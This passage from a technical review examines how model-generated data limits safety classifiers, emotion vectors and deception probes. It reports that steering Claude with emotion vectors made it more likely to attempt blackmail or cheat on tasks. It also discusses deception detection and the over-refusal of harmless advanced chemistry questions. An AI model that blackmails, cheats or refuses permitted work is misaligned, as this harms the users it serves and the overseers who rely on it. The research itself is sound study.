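If a generated dataset omitted one kind of conversation, a high-stakes probe would therefore lose very little, while an instruction probe would lose about a third of its improvement. This helps explain why the probes of McKenzie and colleagues did so well, and it means their result may not hold for other concepts. Most of the lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues tested transferred badly between types of lie, so deception looks more like instruction than high stakes. The study covered only three concepts, so it is hard to predict how much probes for anger or toxicity would lose.

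Adding more generated samples of the same kind doesn't fully solve the problem either. Checkervarty's probes reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on matching samples from existing datasets, but levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 when trained on matching generated samples. For some test sets, prompts written by a model that had read the actual conversations raised that level by up to 0.23. The instructions given to the generating model can therefore matter more than the amount of text it writes.

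### Are generated kinds too alike?

Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. The probes transferred better between kinds of generated sample than between kinds of sample from existing datasets (top two rows of the table).

| Training samples → samples of other kinds | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated → generated | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
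| Existing → existing | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Generated → the main test sets | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Existing → the main test sets | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The generated kinds may resemble each other too closely, perhaps because one model writes them all in a similar way. Alternatively, generated samples may be better for teaching a concept, in which case their advantage should remain when the probes are tested on conversations from existing datasets.

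The bottom two rows show that it mostly disappears. Probes trained on generated samples did slightly better than the others on instruction, about equally well on harmful replies and worse on high-stakes conversations. Their excellent transfer depended on the test text also being generated. This supports the inference, but the same result would appear if the generated samples were just clearer examples of each kind.

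A simpler classifier, which uses only the average difference between positive and negative samples of one kind, gives a similar result. On other kinds of generated sample, its AUROC was 0.95 for high-stakes, 0.85 for harmful and 0.82 for instruction, compared with between 0.60 and 0.63 for all three on existing data. However, the average differences for different generated kinds were nearly perpendicular, so the kinds weren't near-copies of one another.

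The existing datasets also represent human writing imperfectly. ToolACE is synthetic, some of the refusals come from templates, and one test set includes texts that a model rewrote. Each kind has its own source and format, which probably makes transfer between them harder. A comparison using only human-written conversations in a common format would be more informative.

Whatever the cause, the difference could mislead a developer who has only generated data. Checkervarty proposes estimating how many times more samples a mixed dataset needs, compared with a dataset of only the matching kind, as

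*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the AUROC when a probe transfers between them. For instruction, *K* is 6. The generated samples give a *T* of 0.80 and an estimate of 3.0, but the measured value was 6.3. The existing samples give 0.59 and an estimate of 5.1, much closer to their measured value of 4.7. A developer who relied on the generated samples would have planned for about half the data needed.

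### Tests that hide the problem

Toxicity classifiers provide the clearest evidence from text that generated tests can be too easy. Training existing detectors on ToxiGen or PersonaHate improved their results much more on generated tests than on human-written ones.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers trained on real images had higher recall on generated images than on matched real ones. The classifiers had never trained on generated images, so familiarity with them can't explain the difference. But the researchers picked about 50 generated images per method by hand, and may have chosen especially clear ones.

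*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained an image classifier on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifier did badly on real images, but anyone choosing between classifiers by testing them only on generated images would not have noticed. Nobody would train a classifier this way in practice, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

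Generated tests can also be more demanding than human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues compared their generated queries about self-harm with human-written queries and with simpler generated ones. They ran three independent safety classifiers on chatbots' answers, and each classifier flagged more of the answers to the study's new queries than to the others. The classifiers never flagged more than 4.21% of the answers, although the study's own judge rated many of them unsafe. Basing the queries on reports of real harms probably made them harder. A generated test is most likely to hide a failure when it comes from the same model and instructions as the training data.

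### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Generated data can also leave out atypical harmless text, and a classifier trained on it may then block harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures on such errors for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with weapons of mass destruction.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers then translated, paraphrased and otherwise altered these texts to make them more varied, and added harmless text collected through contractors.

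The classifiers caught far fewer harmful texts when the researchers left out the generated harmless texts but kept the pool. This was probably because a classifier that can't tell harmful text from similar harmless text needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms. However, the researchers excluded one batch of harmless examples because it resembled the harmful categories so closely that it added noise.

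The table shows how often the classifiers refused requests. Most of the figures include all refusals, on the assumption that very few real users ask about such weapons.

| Classifier | Tested on | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Real Claude conversations | About 44% |
| Improved version | Real Claude conversations | 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 5,000 real Claude conversations | 0.38 points more than without it |
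| Version for chemical weapons only | 1,000 real chats about chemistry | 3.4 points more than without it |
| Version for chemical weapons only | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Version for chemical weapons only | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a PhD-level benchmark | 26.05% |

The prototype's refusal rate was so high because its developers had prioritized catching harmful text. The increase of 0.38 points was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers*. Yet the same classifiers blocked about a quarter of the advanced chemistry questions. If such questions made up one in a thousand conversations, these refusals would add less than 0.03 points to the overall rate, so a chemist could find the system nearly unusable even if the average refusal rate was very low.

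Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The training data may also have contributed. The chemistry topics on the harmless list were mostly everyday, industrial or school-level, and early experiments suggested that adding wrongly refused categories could reduce such errors.

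In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the next generation of classifiers on data generated by the same method. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same rate for harmless queries over a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, down 87% from 0.38%.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people trying to defeat the system found no single approach that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. A system trained on generated data can therefore be a strong defence, even against deliberately unusual requests.

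It is less clear how much the generated data contributed. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the design, so that a probe that requires little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. In their earlier experiments, they set the classifiers' thresholds to allow refusals in 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. Real text therefore helped keep refusals low even though the training data were largely generated. The overall refusal rate of 0.05% also doesn't show how the system handles advanced chemistry.

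Newer models can still refuse specialised requests at high rates. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of biosecurity screening, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The counts don't distinguish refusals by a separate classifier from refusals by the model itself.

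## Interpretability findings tested on generated data

Interpretability researchers study what a language model represents internally and how this affects its behaviour. Many use generated text, because a model can write matched examples of almost any concept. Developers of safety classifiers can eventually see how their classifiers perform on real conversations, but a researcher who says that a direction in a model's activations represents fear may never have a comparable test.

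### Whose concept of fear

Such a claim could be about the model's concept of fear or about people's. Stories that the model wrote may be suitable for testing a claim about its own concept. If its frightened characters always have racing hearts, the stories correctly represent how the model writes fear.

Even so, the stories may not cover every way the model uses the concept, since it also has to respond to frightened users. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which compares twelve models, mainly uses third-person descriptions of emotion because role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction that researchers find.

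Other claims are about the human concept, such as the claim that a probe recognises fear in users' messages or that a model arranges emotions as people do. Evidence from generated stories then needs independent support from people's writing or judgements, and stories with too few unusual kinds of fear would misrepresent the concept.

### How to compute an emotion vector

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations, computed from texts that express one emotion. The main reference point for recent work is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed such vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell describes their method in detail and repeats it on another model in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026).

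Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of emotion and topic, or 205,200 in all. The researchers told Claude to write about a character who feels the emotion, without using the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling clearly through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Every emotion had the same topics, so broad differences in subject matter couldn't be mistaken for differences in emotion.

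The researchers ran the stories through Claude and recorded its activations at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They averaged these over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all 1,200 stories about that emotion. If *a*ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, the emotion vector is

*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − (1/171) Σ *a*ₖ

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

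Some of what remains may still have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce it, the researchers ran neutral dialogues through the model and found the principal components of the activations. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in which they vary most. The second is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers took enough components, *p*ₖ, to account for half the variation in the neutral text, and removed them from each emotion vector:

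*v*ₑ′ = *v*ₑ − Σ (*v*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

Finally, they found the principal components of the 171 cleaned vectors and compared them with ratings that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. In that study, 300 people had rated emotion words for valence (pleasantness) and arousal, and 45 of the words matched ones on the new list. The emotions' positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and their positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. The two main axes therefore resembled those of the circumplex.

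### What an average leaves out

An emotion vector gives only the centre of an emotion's stories relative to those of other emotions, not how much the stories vary. A thousand near-identical accounts of fear could therefore produce the same vector as a thousand very different ones.

The correlation with human ratings also ignores scale. In the invented example of anger and disgust, subtracting the mean puts the centres of the two emotions at −1 and 1 in the human data and at −1.5 and 1.5 in the generated data. The generated vectors are longer but point the same way.

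If every emotion moved outwards by the same factor, the correlation with human ratings wouldn't change, so this test couldn't distinguish the two datasets in the example, despite their very different separation ratios. A correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that the model places emotions in roughly the right order from unpleasant to pleasant, but it doesn't measure how distinct or varied they are. The model could still have all of the excessive separation that CoRE found in models' ratings.

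If a dataset loses one side of a category, the category's average moves. Losing most of the icily polite messages, for example, would shift the average for anger towards open accusation. A vector computed from the remaining messages would point in a somewhat different direction from one computed from angry messages written by people.

### The replication on Gemma

Hollowell used Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google. The original stories weren't public, so Hollowell used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate another 205,200 from the same prompt. The vectors therefore show how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's writing, not in its own or in people's.

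Of 300 stories checked, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and none used the banned word. This supports the labels but doesn't show how varied the stories are.

The table also includes a simpler version of the analysis that used only Gemma's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for each token before any layer processes the text. Their average over a story reflects which words the story contains, but not their order or context.

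| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma's word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Variation along the first component | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variation along the second component | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | – | 0.987 | 0.960 |

The valence result is close to the original. With only 45 emotions to compare, Gemma's 95% confidence interval is 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's figure.

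The arousal figures are even closer, but Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the axis was unstable. Arousal's correlation with the second component was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and became reliably positive only from layer 27. The correlation also depended on which emotions were included. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation was 0.43, and in two thirds of the sets arousal no longer aligned with the second component. The second and third components together predict arousal fairly well, so Gemma's activations contain information about it, but arousal doesn't consistently have its own axis.

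The emotion vectors also didn't fall into sharply separated groups, even though they were computed from generated stories. Hollowell sorted them into ten groups with an algorithm that starts from random positions. Groupings from different starts agreed only moderately, averaging 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical groups. Emotions such as "infatuated" and "embarrassed" often changed groups, while the most typical members of each group stayed together.

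### Words that give the emotion away

The embedding results show that much of the structure comes from the words in the stories. Stories about being afraid must share a lot of vocabulary with stories about being scared, although neither set names the emotion. Arousal is the exception, and seems to require processing by Gemma's layers.

People also express emotions through their choice of words, so this doesn't make the valence axis spurious. But if Claude uses a narrower vocabulary for fear than people do, the vectors will reflect Claude's vocabulary.

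Human-written text can be worse in this respect, because it often names the emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) criticises studies whose test texts contain emotion words, including those that use GoEmotions, a dataset of human-written Reddit comments. It compares these studies to a depression questionnaire that detects only patients who say they are depressed.

To address this problem, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides texts that convey emotion without emotion words. Probes on six models detected emotion in them with an AUROC of 1.000, so detection doesn't depend on those words. However, a perfect score may also mean the texts are unusually easy to tell apart. Removing emotion words doesn't remove other clues, as the shared vocabulary of Claude's stories shows.

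### Changing the author of the stories

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the stories. It should matter little if the stories only reveal what a model represents. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote a set of stories about the same 171 emotions, and the researchers computed emotion vectors for both models from both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

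| | Apertus's stories | Gemma's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, in Apertus | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence, in Gemma | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal, in Apertus | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Arousal, in Gemma | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Switching to Gemma's stories made little difference to the correlation for valence, but it more than doubled the correlation for arousal in Apertus and nearly doubled it in Gemma. Both models improved, so the cause can't be that each model handles its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they didn't analyse the stories to check.

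The study used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original. If the stories were equally varied, the random error in each average would be about 12 times as large. Both models processed the same stories, so an unrepresentative set would affect both. The arousal result could therefore depend on which nine stories a model happened to produce, rather than on a lasting difference between the two authors. Testing several sets from each author would help settle this.

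In either case, the same model can appear to have a weak or a moderate arousal axis, depending on which stories are used to measure it. Even a claim about a model's own concept therefore needs testing on more than one set of texts.

Human-written text gives similar results for valence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 27 emotions from GoEmotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at 0.89, but no component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. These correlations used the model's own ratings of emotion words, though they found that fitting the axes to human ratings worked about as well or better.

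Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 may not mean that generated stories exaggerate arousal. The median with 27 emotions was only 0.43, so the difference may come from the number of emotions. The finding that valence is the main axis is much safer, because it holds for stories from three models and for comments written by people.

### The circularity argument

A sceptic can argue that this research goes in a circle:

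- An emotion vector is an average of generated texts.
- Those texts share a stereotype of the emotion.
- Researchers test the vector on similar texts, or on ratings of emotion words that call the same stereotype to mind.
- A vector that represented only the stereotype would therefore pass, so passing is little evidence that it represents the human emotion.

The vector is computed as an average, but averaging doesn't create a stereotype. An average of varied human texts would also lie somewhere in the middle of the category and leave out the variation.

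The claim that the stories share a stereotype is plausible. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that their vectors "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion", a warning Hollowell quotes. Their prompt, like PersonaGen's, also required the emotion to be clear. But neither they nor Hollowell compared the stories with human-written ones, and Hollowell lists that comparison as future work.

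A related study, *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), shows how a typical scene can be mistaken for an emotion. It looked in Llama for features, which are components that a separate network extracts from a model's activations. Among the features that seemed to represent emotions, the one for boredom promoted words such as "wait" and "patience", the one for excitement promoted "festival" and "concert", and the one for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk". People are often bored while waiting, but they can also be bored at a festival. The 100 shared topics in Claude's stories reduce this problem but don't remove it, since Claude could still make bored characters wait for something whatever the topic.

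The argument that the evidence is circular is weakest for the word ratings. Claude didn't produce the 1977 ratings, and the vectors could have failed to correlate with them. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times and never got a correlation as high as the one with the original labels on either axis.

Sun and colleagues made a larger comparison, with human ratings of 44,728 words. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the low arousal correlation partly to the lack of context, since a word such as "run" could describe a panic or a gentle jog.

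Word ratings still can't show whether a vector covers unusual forms of an emotion. Someone who rates "anger" as unpleasant probably has ordinary anger in mind, not the half-amused kind. The correlations therefore support a claim only about how typical human emotions relate to one another.

### Fear and racing hearts

Hollowell also tested the vectors on text from outside the story collection, using 47,274 documents from four public collections, and looked at where each vector activated most strongly. Two of the four collections are chatbot conversations, so models wrote some of this text as well.

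Most of the passages with the strongest activations suited their emotions, but there were strange exceptions, such as a combustion engine patent that ranked among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". For 53% of the vectors, the single strongest token was uninformative (a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the"). The figure for random directions in a similar test was 66%, so the emotion vectors were better than chance, but not by much.

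The vectors for related emotions also tended to pick out the same text. Hollowell took the 20 strongest passages for each of 16 fear-related words. The peaks in these 320 passages fell on only 72 distinct tokens, and Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector".

This looks like a stereotype that the vectors picked up from the stories. The prompt asked Claude to convey emotions through bodily sensations, among other things, and a pounding heart is an obvious way to show fear. But human authors use it too, so only a comparison with human stories could show whether Claude relies on it more.

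Hollowell's best-looking result on outside text is harder to interpret. For each pair of emotions, the study compared the similarity of the two vectors with how closely their activations rose and fell together across 831,703 tokens. The two measures had a correlation of 0.907 over 14,535 pairs. But some of this agreement is built in. If activations, *h*, varied equally in every direction, then for any two vectors

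corr(*h* · *v*₁, *h* · *v*₂) = cos(*v*₁, *v*₂)

where the cosine measures how similar the vectors' directions are. The two measures would then agree perfectly for any set of directions, even random ones. Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, so the result isn't guaranteed, but a comparison with random directions would show how much of it is specific to emotion.

Looking at the strongest activations also can't show which cases a vector fails to detect. An angry but icily polite message that barely activates the anger vector would never appear among the top passages. Finding such cases requires text that people have labelled, with the unusual examples left in.

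### Changing the model's behaviour

Researchers can also test a vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model writes. Van der Ben and colleagues report that when Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion vectors, its preferences changed and it became more likely to attempt blackmail or cheat on tasks.

These effects are evidence that the vectors aren't just a by-product of the stories, because the vectors influence what Claude does in quite different situations. This supports claims about Claude's own concepts more strongly than claims about human emotion, since a direction that represented only stereotyped desperation could also make a model behave badly.

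Sun and colleagues found similar effects with directions computed from human-written comments. Steering towards positive valence raised the valence of Llama's answers by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. A separate model trained on rated text scored the answers.

Steering along the arousal axis also changed how often Llama refused requests. On one benchmark, lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens partly through individual words. "Sorry" and "sure" have different positions on the two axes, so steering makes one or the other more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. If so, steering along a direction can change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with emotion.

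A probe can also find information that the model hardly uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed eight emotion directions from GoEmotions in two small Qwen models. Using only tweets' scores on these directions, a probe classified the tweets as positive or negative with 89% accuracy for the smaller model and 91% for the larger.

Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models themselves classify the tweets. For comparison, they made a change of the same overall size by removing random directions. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews, the extra loss was below one point for both models and not statistically significant. The models may have used other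 directions that carry the same information, so this doesn't show that emotion is irrelevant to their classifications. But they depend on these particular directions much less than the probe's accuracy suggests.

### The case for exaggerated examples

Some researchers use exaggerated examples on purpose. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) computed directions from neutral sentences that had versions in several emotions. The versions share most of their content and differ mainly in emotion. The researchers called these "clean, maximally polarized affect directions" and tested them only on human-written text.

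In the anger and disgust example, the generated categories are further apart and vary less, so a researcher needs far fewer texts to find the direction from one to the other. Estimating the distance between them with the same relative precision would take about 20 times as many human texts. But the direction will be right only if anger and disgust differ in the same way in the exaggerated texts as in ordinary ones.

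Reichman and colleagues tested this on eight datasets that included tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and old German plays. They computed the centre of each emotion in each dataset and compared its direction with that from the generated sentences. Average cosines were between 0.83 and 0.94 for the five models, where 1 means the same direction. This is encouraging, but cosines between different emotions would be a useful baseline, because activations for unrelated texts can also point in similar directions.

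The directions were less successful at classifying individual texts. When the researchers represented activations using only the space found from the generated sentences, linear probes identified the emotion of human-written texts with 39% to 47% accuracy. This was above chance but much lower than one might expect from cosines around 0.9, since an emotion's centre can be in the right place even when many of the texts around it are hard to classify.

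Distances between texts also didn't always carry over. In the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, about half the layers heavily distorted the distances found in the generated data. Reichman and colleagues therefore limit their main claim to the directions of emotions and don't claim that the distances match. Their study supports using exaggerated examples to find a direction and then testing it on human text, but not using the same examples to measure how far apart human emotions are or how much each one varies.

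They also trained a small network to steer the models towards a chosen emotion. On English text, this raised the rate at which Llama identified the chosen emotion from 9% to 83%. OLMo improved the most on average across languages, even though its distances were the most distorted. Successful steering therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's emotion space has the same structure for generated and human text.

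### Sixteen types of deception

The circularity argument applies to any concept that researchers both define and test with generated examples. Lie detectors often fail to transfer between types of lie, so *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tried a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery.

For each type of deception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one instruction to be honest and one to deceive in that way. The researchers put each instruction before the same factual statements and trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations to identify which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would detect the instruction rather than whether the statement was true.

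Natarajan and colleagues then generated a test set for each type of deception by telling a model to deceive in that way or not to. The probe trained for a given type ranked among the top three on its own test set in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. It beat a general deception probe in 12 cases. AUROCs reached 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes, but many of the other probes also scored highly on those sets. They conclude that the probes partly share a general signal of intent to deceive.

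In both these tests and the training data, a model receives an instruction that describes the type of deception, although the wording differs. A probe could do well on the tests by detecting the effect of such an instruction, even if it couldn't detect a model bluffing without one.

Ten separate deception datasets provide a harder test. They contain Gemma's own answers in more varied situations, such as representing a company under pressure to protect its reputation.

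| Probe | Average AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate samples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen from the results | 0.797 |
| Trained on part of the same dataset | at least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The specialised probes look useful, but the figure of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores. When they picked the best probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. The last row shows that Gemma's activations contain nearly all the information needed to separate honest from deceptive answers in these datasets, so the generated training material must be missing much of it.

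Natarajan and colleagues regard the generated tests as evidence that a developer who knows which type of deception to expect could reach the higher score. That may be true for some types, but scores near 1 on the generated sets for evasion and hoaxes are poor predictors of performance on the other datasets, where even the best choice of probe averaged 0.797.

### Probes for ambition, envy and other concepts

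Some recent papers on concept probes acknowledge the problem. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short texts, one with the concept and one without, using sentences from old books as templates. In one pair, the first text has a character who wants to reach a million followers within a year, and the second has a character who only wants followers to see something. Because both texts share a template, sentence structure doesn't give away the label.

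The probe for ambition was about 91% accurate in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. A probe that used only the average of the text's word embeddings was 87% accurate, so most of the labels in these short texts can be predicted from vocabulary alone. In longer stories, where the concept appeared in only two sentences, averages no longer worked, but the score of a probe on the latest token's activations still rose and fell at the right places. This shows that the model's processing adds information beyond vocabulary, although GPT-4o wrote these stories too.

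Abdelwahab and colleagues say that their accuracy figures may mislead, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples from the same prompt. The probes have learned to recognise ambition as GPT-4o portrays it, and the tests can't show how well this matches ambition in human writing.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) examined 17 concepts in 29 models using pairs of passages from 14 text generators. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two sides of its pairs by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The direction clearly matters for telling these passages apart, but this doesn't show that the passages represent the concept well.

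In a companion study, 31 people reviewed 180 of the pairs and found problems that the probes couldn't reveal. They judged at least 76% of the pairs valid for most concepts, but only about 63% for deception. Many of the supposedly neutral passages expressed the opposite of deception instead of leaving the subject out. A probe can separate deceptive passages from conspicuously honest ones, but that doesn't show that it detects whether deception is present.

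Leaving out any one of the 14 generators made little difference to the results, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's habits. But all 14 are language models and may share habits. Henry notes that the findings could reflect the way such models express a contrast. He

nry specifies a direct test, using human-written pairs and a control in a matching style, but has not run it.

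## Correcting generated datasets with human data

Researchers can improve a generated dataset with a small sample of human text by using it to change what the model writes, adding it to the training data, or using it to correct a statistic afterwards. Filling a gap in a category requires new texts, either from people or from a better prompt, because a statistical correction only changes the weight of the existing data.

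### Human examples for the generator

The simplest method is to put a few human-written texts, called seeds, in the prompt. Li and colleagues chose seeds at random and told GPT-3.5 to imitate them without merely rewriting them. On emotional tweets, this closed about a third of the gap in scores between classifiers trained on generated text and those trained on real text.

Seeding prompts with randomly chosen human messages can, in principle, restore a category's structure, because the seeds will roughly match the human proportions. If one angry human message in ten is icily polite and each prompt has one seed, about one prompt in ten will contain an icily polite message. But this works only if the model copies how the seed expresses anger and not just its subject, and a higher classifier score doesn't show that it did.

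Fine-tuning the generator on human answers has clearer evidence behind it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by how often two answers to the same question match, and compares the model's rate with the human one:

*R* = Σ *q*(*a*)² / Σ *p*(*a*)²

Here *q*(*a*) is the share of the model's answers that are *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the same share for people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio of 2 means the model effectively uses half as many different answers as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1. Smaller training sets sometimes made the ratio worse. On one survey, one model's ratio rose from near 1 to 2.22 before recovering.

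These were survey questions with fixed options, not labelled texts. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee the right mix, since a model that swapped the shares of accusation and sarcasm would still score 1. A team with 3,000 human examples of its categories may be able to train a classifier on them directly.

### A spread of answers and several models

Verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities, mainly restores variety. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of texts were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the prompt raised ratings from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. The prompt can also ask only for answers below a chosen probability, and lower limits gave more varied texts. Researchers can get unusual examples this way, but they pick the limit themselves, so nothing ensures that unusual examples appear as often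 as they do among people.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests using such prompts to ask for the whole distribution in one reply, instead of one answer at a time. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. When GPT-4o gave one answer at a time, its average error on five simple targets was 0.52, and showing it examples lowered this only to 0.50. When it listed the probabilities in a single reply, the error was 0.03. On opinion questions, the error against real survey results was 0.22 for a single description of the distribution and 0.46 for the pooled answers of simulated people.

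A dataset builder could therefore ask a model how common each kind of anger is, then request texts in those proportions. This would correct the proportions of the listed kinds to the extent that the model's estimates are right. Counting the proportions in a human sample would be safer, given the error of 0.22. Neither method helps with kinds missing from the list. Such omissions matter most for concepts where learning one kind of example teaches a classifier little about the others.

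Using several source models has a smaller effect than using human data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to general questions. The answers came from one model, several models or people. The study then measured how predictable the fine-tuned model's new answers were to the original Llama. It used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. The average was 1.26 after training on one source, 1.38 after several and 2.68 after human text, so using several sources closed less than a tenth of the gap between one source and people. This is a measure of wording, and the data had no emotion or toxicity labels whose structure could be compared. Combining user simulators also closed little of the gap between simulated and human behaviour.

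### Matching the human distribution

Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, try to match human text directly. Their system, SynAlign, repeatedly picks the human texts least like those it has already used. A model summarises the attributes of these texts, such as their content and style, and writes new texts with the same attributes. The system then gives each generated text a weight, *w*ⱼ, chosen so that the weighted average of the generated embeddings, *g*ⱼ, is close to the average of the human ones, *h*ᵢ:

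(1/*M*) Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *h*ᵢ

Finally, it draws a new dataset from the generated texts according to these weights. The table shows how far several generated datasets were from the human one. A lower number means a closer match.

| Distance from human text | Film reviews | News topics | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.192 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Prompt listing varied attributes | 0.037 | 0.091 | 0.164 |
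| SynAlign, random selection | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| SynAlign, weighted selection | 0.008 | 0.052 | 0.107 |

Ren and colleagues say the weighted version was consistently the closest to the human data, but the plain prompt was closer on two of the three datasets. On film reviews, nearly all the improvement came from how SynAlign wrote the texts, before any weighting. Its film reviews still contained 7,400 different words, compared with 13,000 in the human reviews.

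SynAlign still produced the most useful training data. Adding its weighted texts to the full human datasets raised a BERT classifier's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, more than adding the plain prompt's texts did on all three tasks. Closer resemblance to human text did not mean more useful training data here, just as greater realism did not for hate speech.

The distances are measured over each whole dataset, so they don't show whether any single category has the right shape. Matching averages is also a weak requirement. In the invented example of anger and disgust, the human and generated texts both average 1, so the weights would correct nothing, even though the separation ratio is 6 in the generated texts and 1.3 in the human texts.

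### Mixing in human texts

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports experiments on mixing human and generated training data, using eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions about a passage. Ashok and May kept the amount of training data fixed, replaced more and more of the human examples with generated ones, and tested on human examples. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered performance only slightly, while replacing the last 10% lowered it sharply. With 5,000 training examples, including 125 human ones gave reliably better results than using only generated ones.

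Ashok and May also estimated how many extra generated examples would help as much as 200 human ones. The median was 237 for a set of factual claims, about 6,000 for a set of reasoning questions and about 37,000 for questions about fairy tales. The largest figures come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, so they indicate little more than that the number is very large.

Among the factual claims, 20% of the human examples were duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the generated ones. The human examples still trained better models, so greater variety doesn't explain their advantage.

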